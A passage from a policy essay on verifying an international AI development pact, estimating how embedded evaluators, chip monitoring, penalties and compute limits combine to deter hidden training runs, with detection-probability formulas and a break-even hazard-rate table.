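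*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A refusal would be a warning sign for other members of a pact, but they would not know what it concerned.

Assessors are more likely to catch skipped tests and weak monitoring than hidden projects. They can also notice problems earlier than outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose too early in development for tests of finished models to have caught it.

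### How detectors, penalties and delays combine

If several detectors work independently and detector *i* has a probability *P*ᵢ of exposing a breach in time, the chance that at least one does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*₁)(1 − *P*₂)…(1 − *P*ₙ)

Suppose embedded assessors had a 20 percent chance of exposing a hidden training run within six months. Adding them to existing detectors, which have an 8.3 percent chance, would raise the total to 27 percent and reduce the penalty needed from 11 times the prize to less than three times. If chip monitoring were added instead and had a 50 percent chance, the total would be 54 percent, and a penalty slightly smaller than the prize would be enough. The 20 and 50 percent figures are hypothetical, since nobody knows how often assessors or monitors would succeed.

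Treating detectors as independent probably overstates how many breaches they would catch together. Three independent detectors that each catch 30 percent of breaches would together catch 66 percent. But if half of all breaches are so well hidden that no detector can find them, and each detector catches 60 percent of the other half, each still catches 30 percent overall, but together they catch only 47 percent. Assessors who depend on employees for information would tend to miss the same breaches that employees miss. Chip monitors would share fewer of these gaps, because power meter readings do not depend on whether employees are loyal to the developer.

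With a constant total hazard rate *h*, the condition for deterring a hidden project that pays off after a time *τ* becomes

*hτ* ≥ ln(1 + *G*/*F*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side grows with the rate of detection and the time available, and the right side shrinks as the penalty grows. The table gives the monthly hazard rate at which cheating breaks even.

| Time until the breach pays off | Penalty equal to the prize | 3 × the prize | 10 × the prize |
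|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| 6 months | 12% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 5.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 2 years | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

When corporate frauds are only a few months old, all detectors together expose about 1.6 percent of those still hidden each month, and employees expose about 0.2 percent. These rates fall as frauds age, because the frauds that nobody will ever expose make up a growing share of those still hidden. If the penalty is three times the prize and a breach takes six months to pay off, a pact would need to raise detection by another 3.2 percentage points a month to make breaches unprofitable. If all of that increase came from employees, they would have to expose breaches 17 times as fast as they expose fraud. The pact could instead leave detection as it is and make a breach take about two and a half years to pay off.

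The draft treaty would slow a breach by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored facilities. A training run at the treaty's limit takes about a month on a thousand H100s, but would take about five years on 16. At the rates measured for fraud, the chance that somebody exposed the run before it finished would rise from under 2 percent to about 31 percent. The penalty needed to make the breach unprofitable would fall from more than 60 times the prize to just over twice. Employees alone would still have less than a 4 percent chance of exposing the run in time.

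A cheat could try to regain the lost time by linking many small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in this kind of distributed training may force inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. But every additional site would need equipment, electricity and people to run it, which would add potential witnesses.
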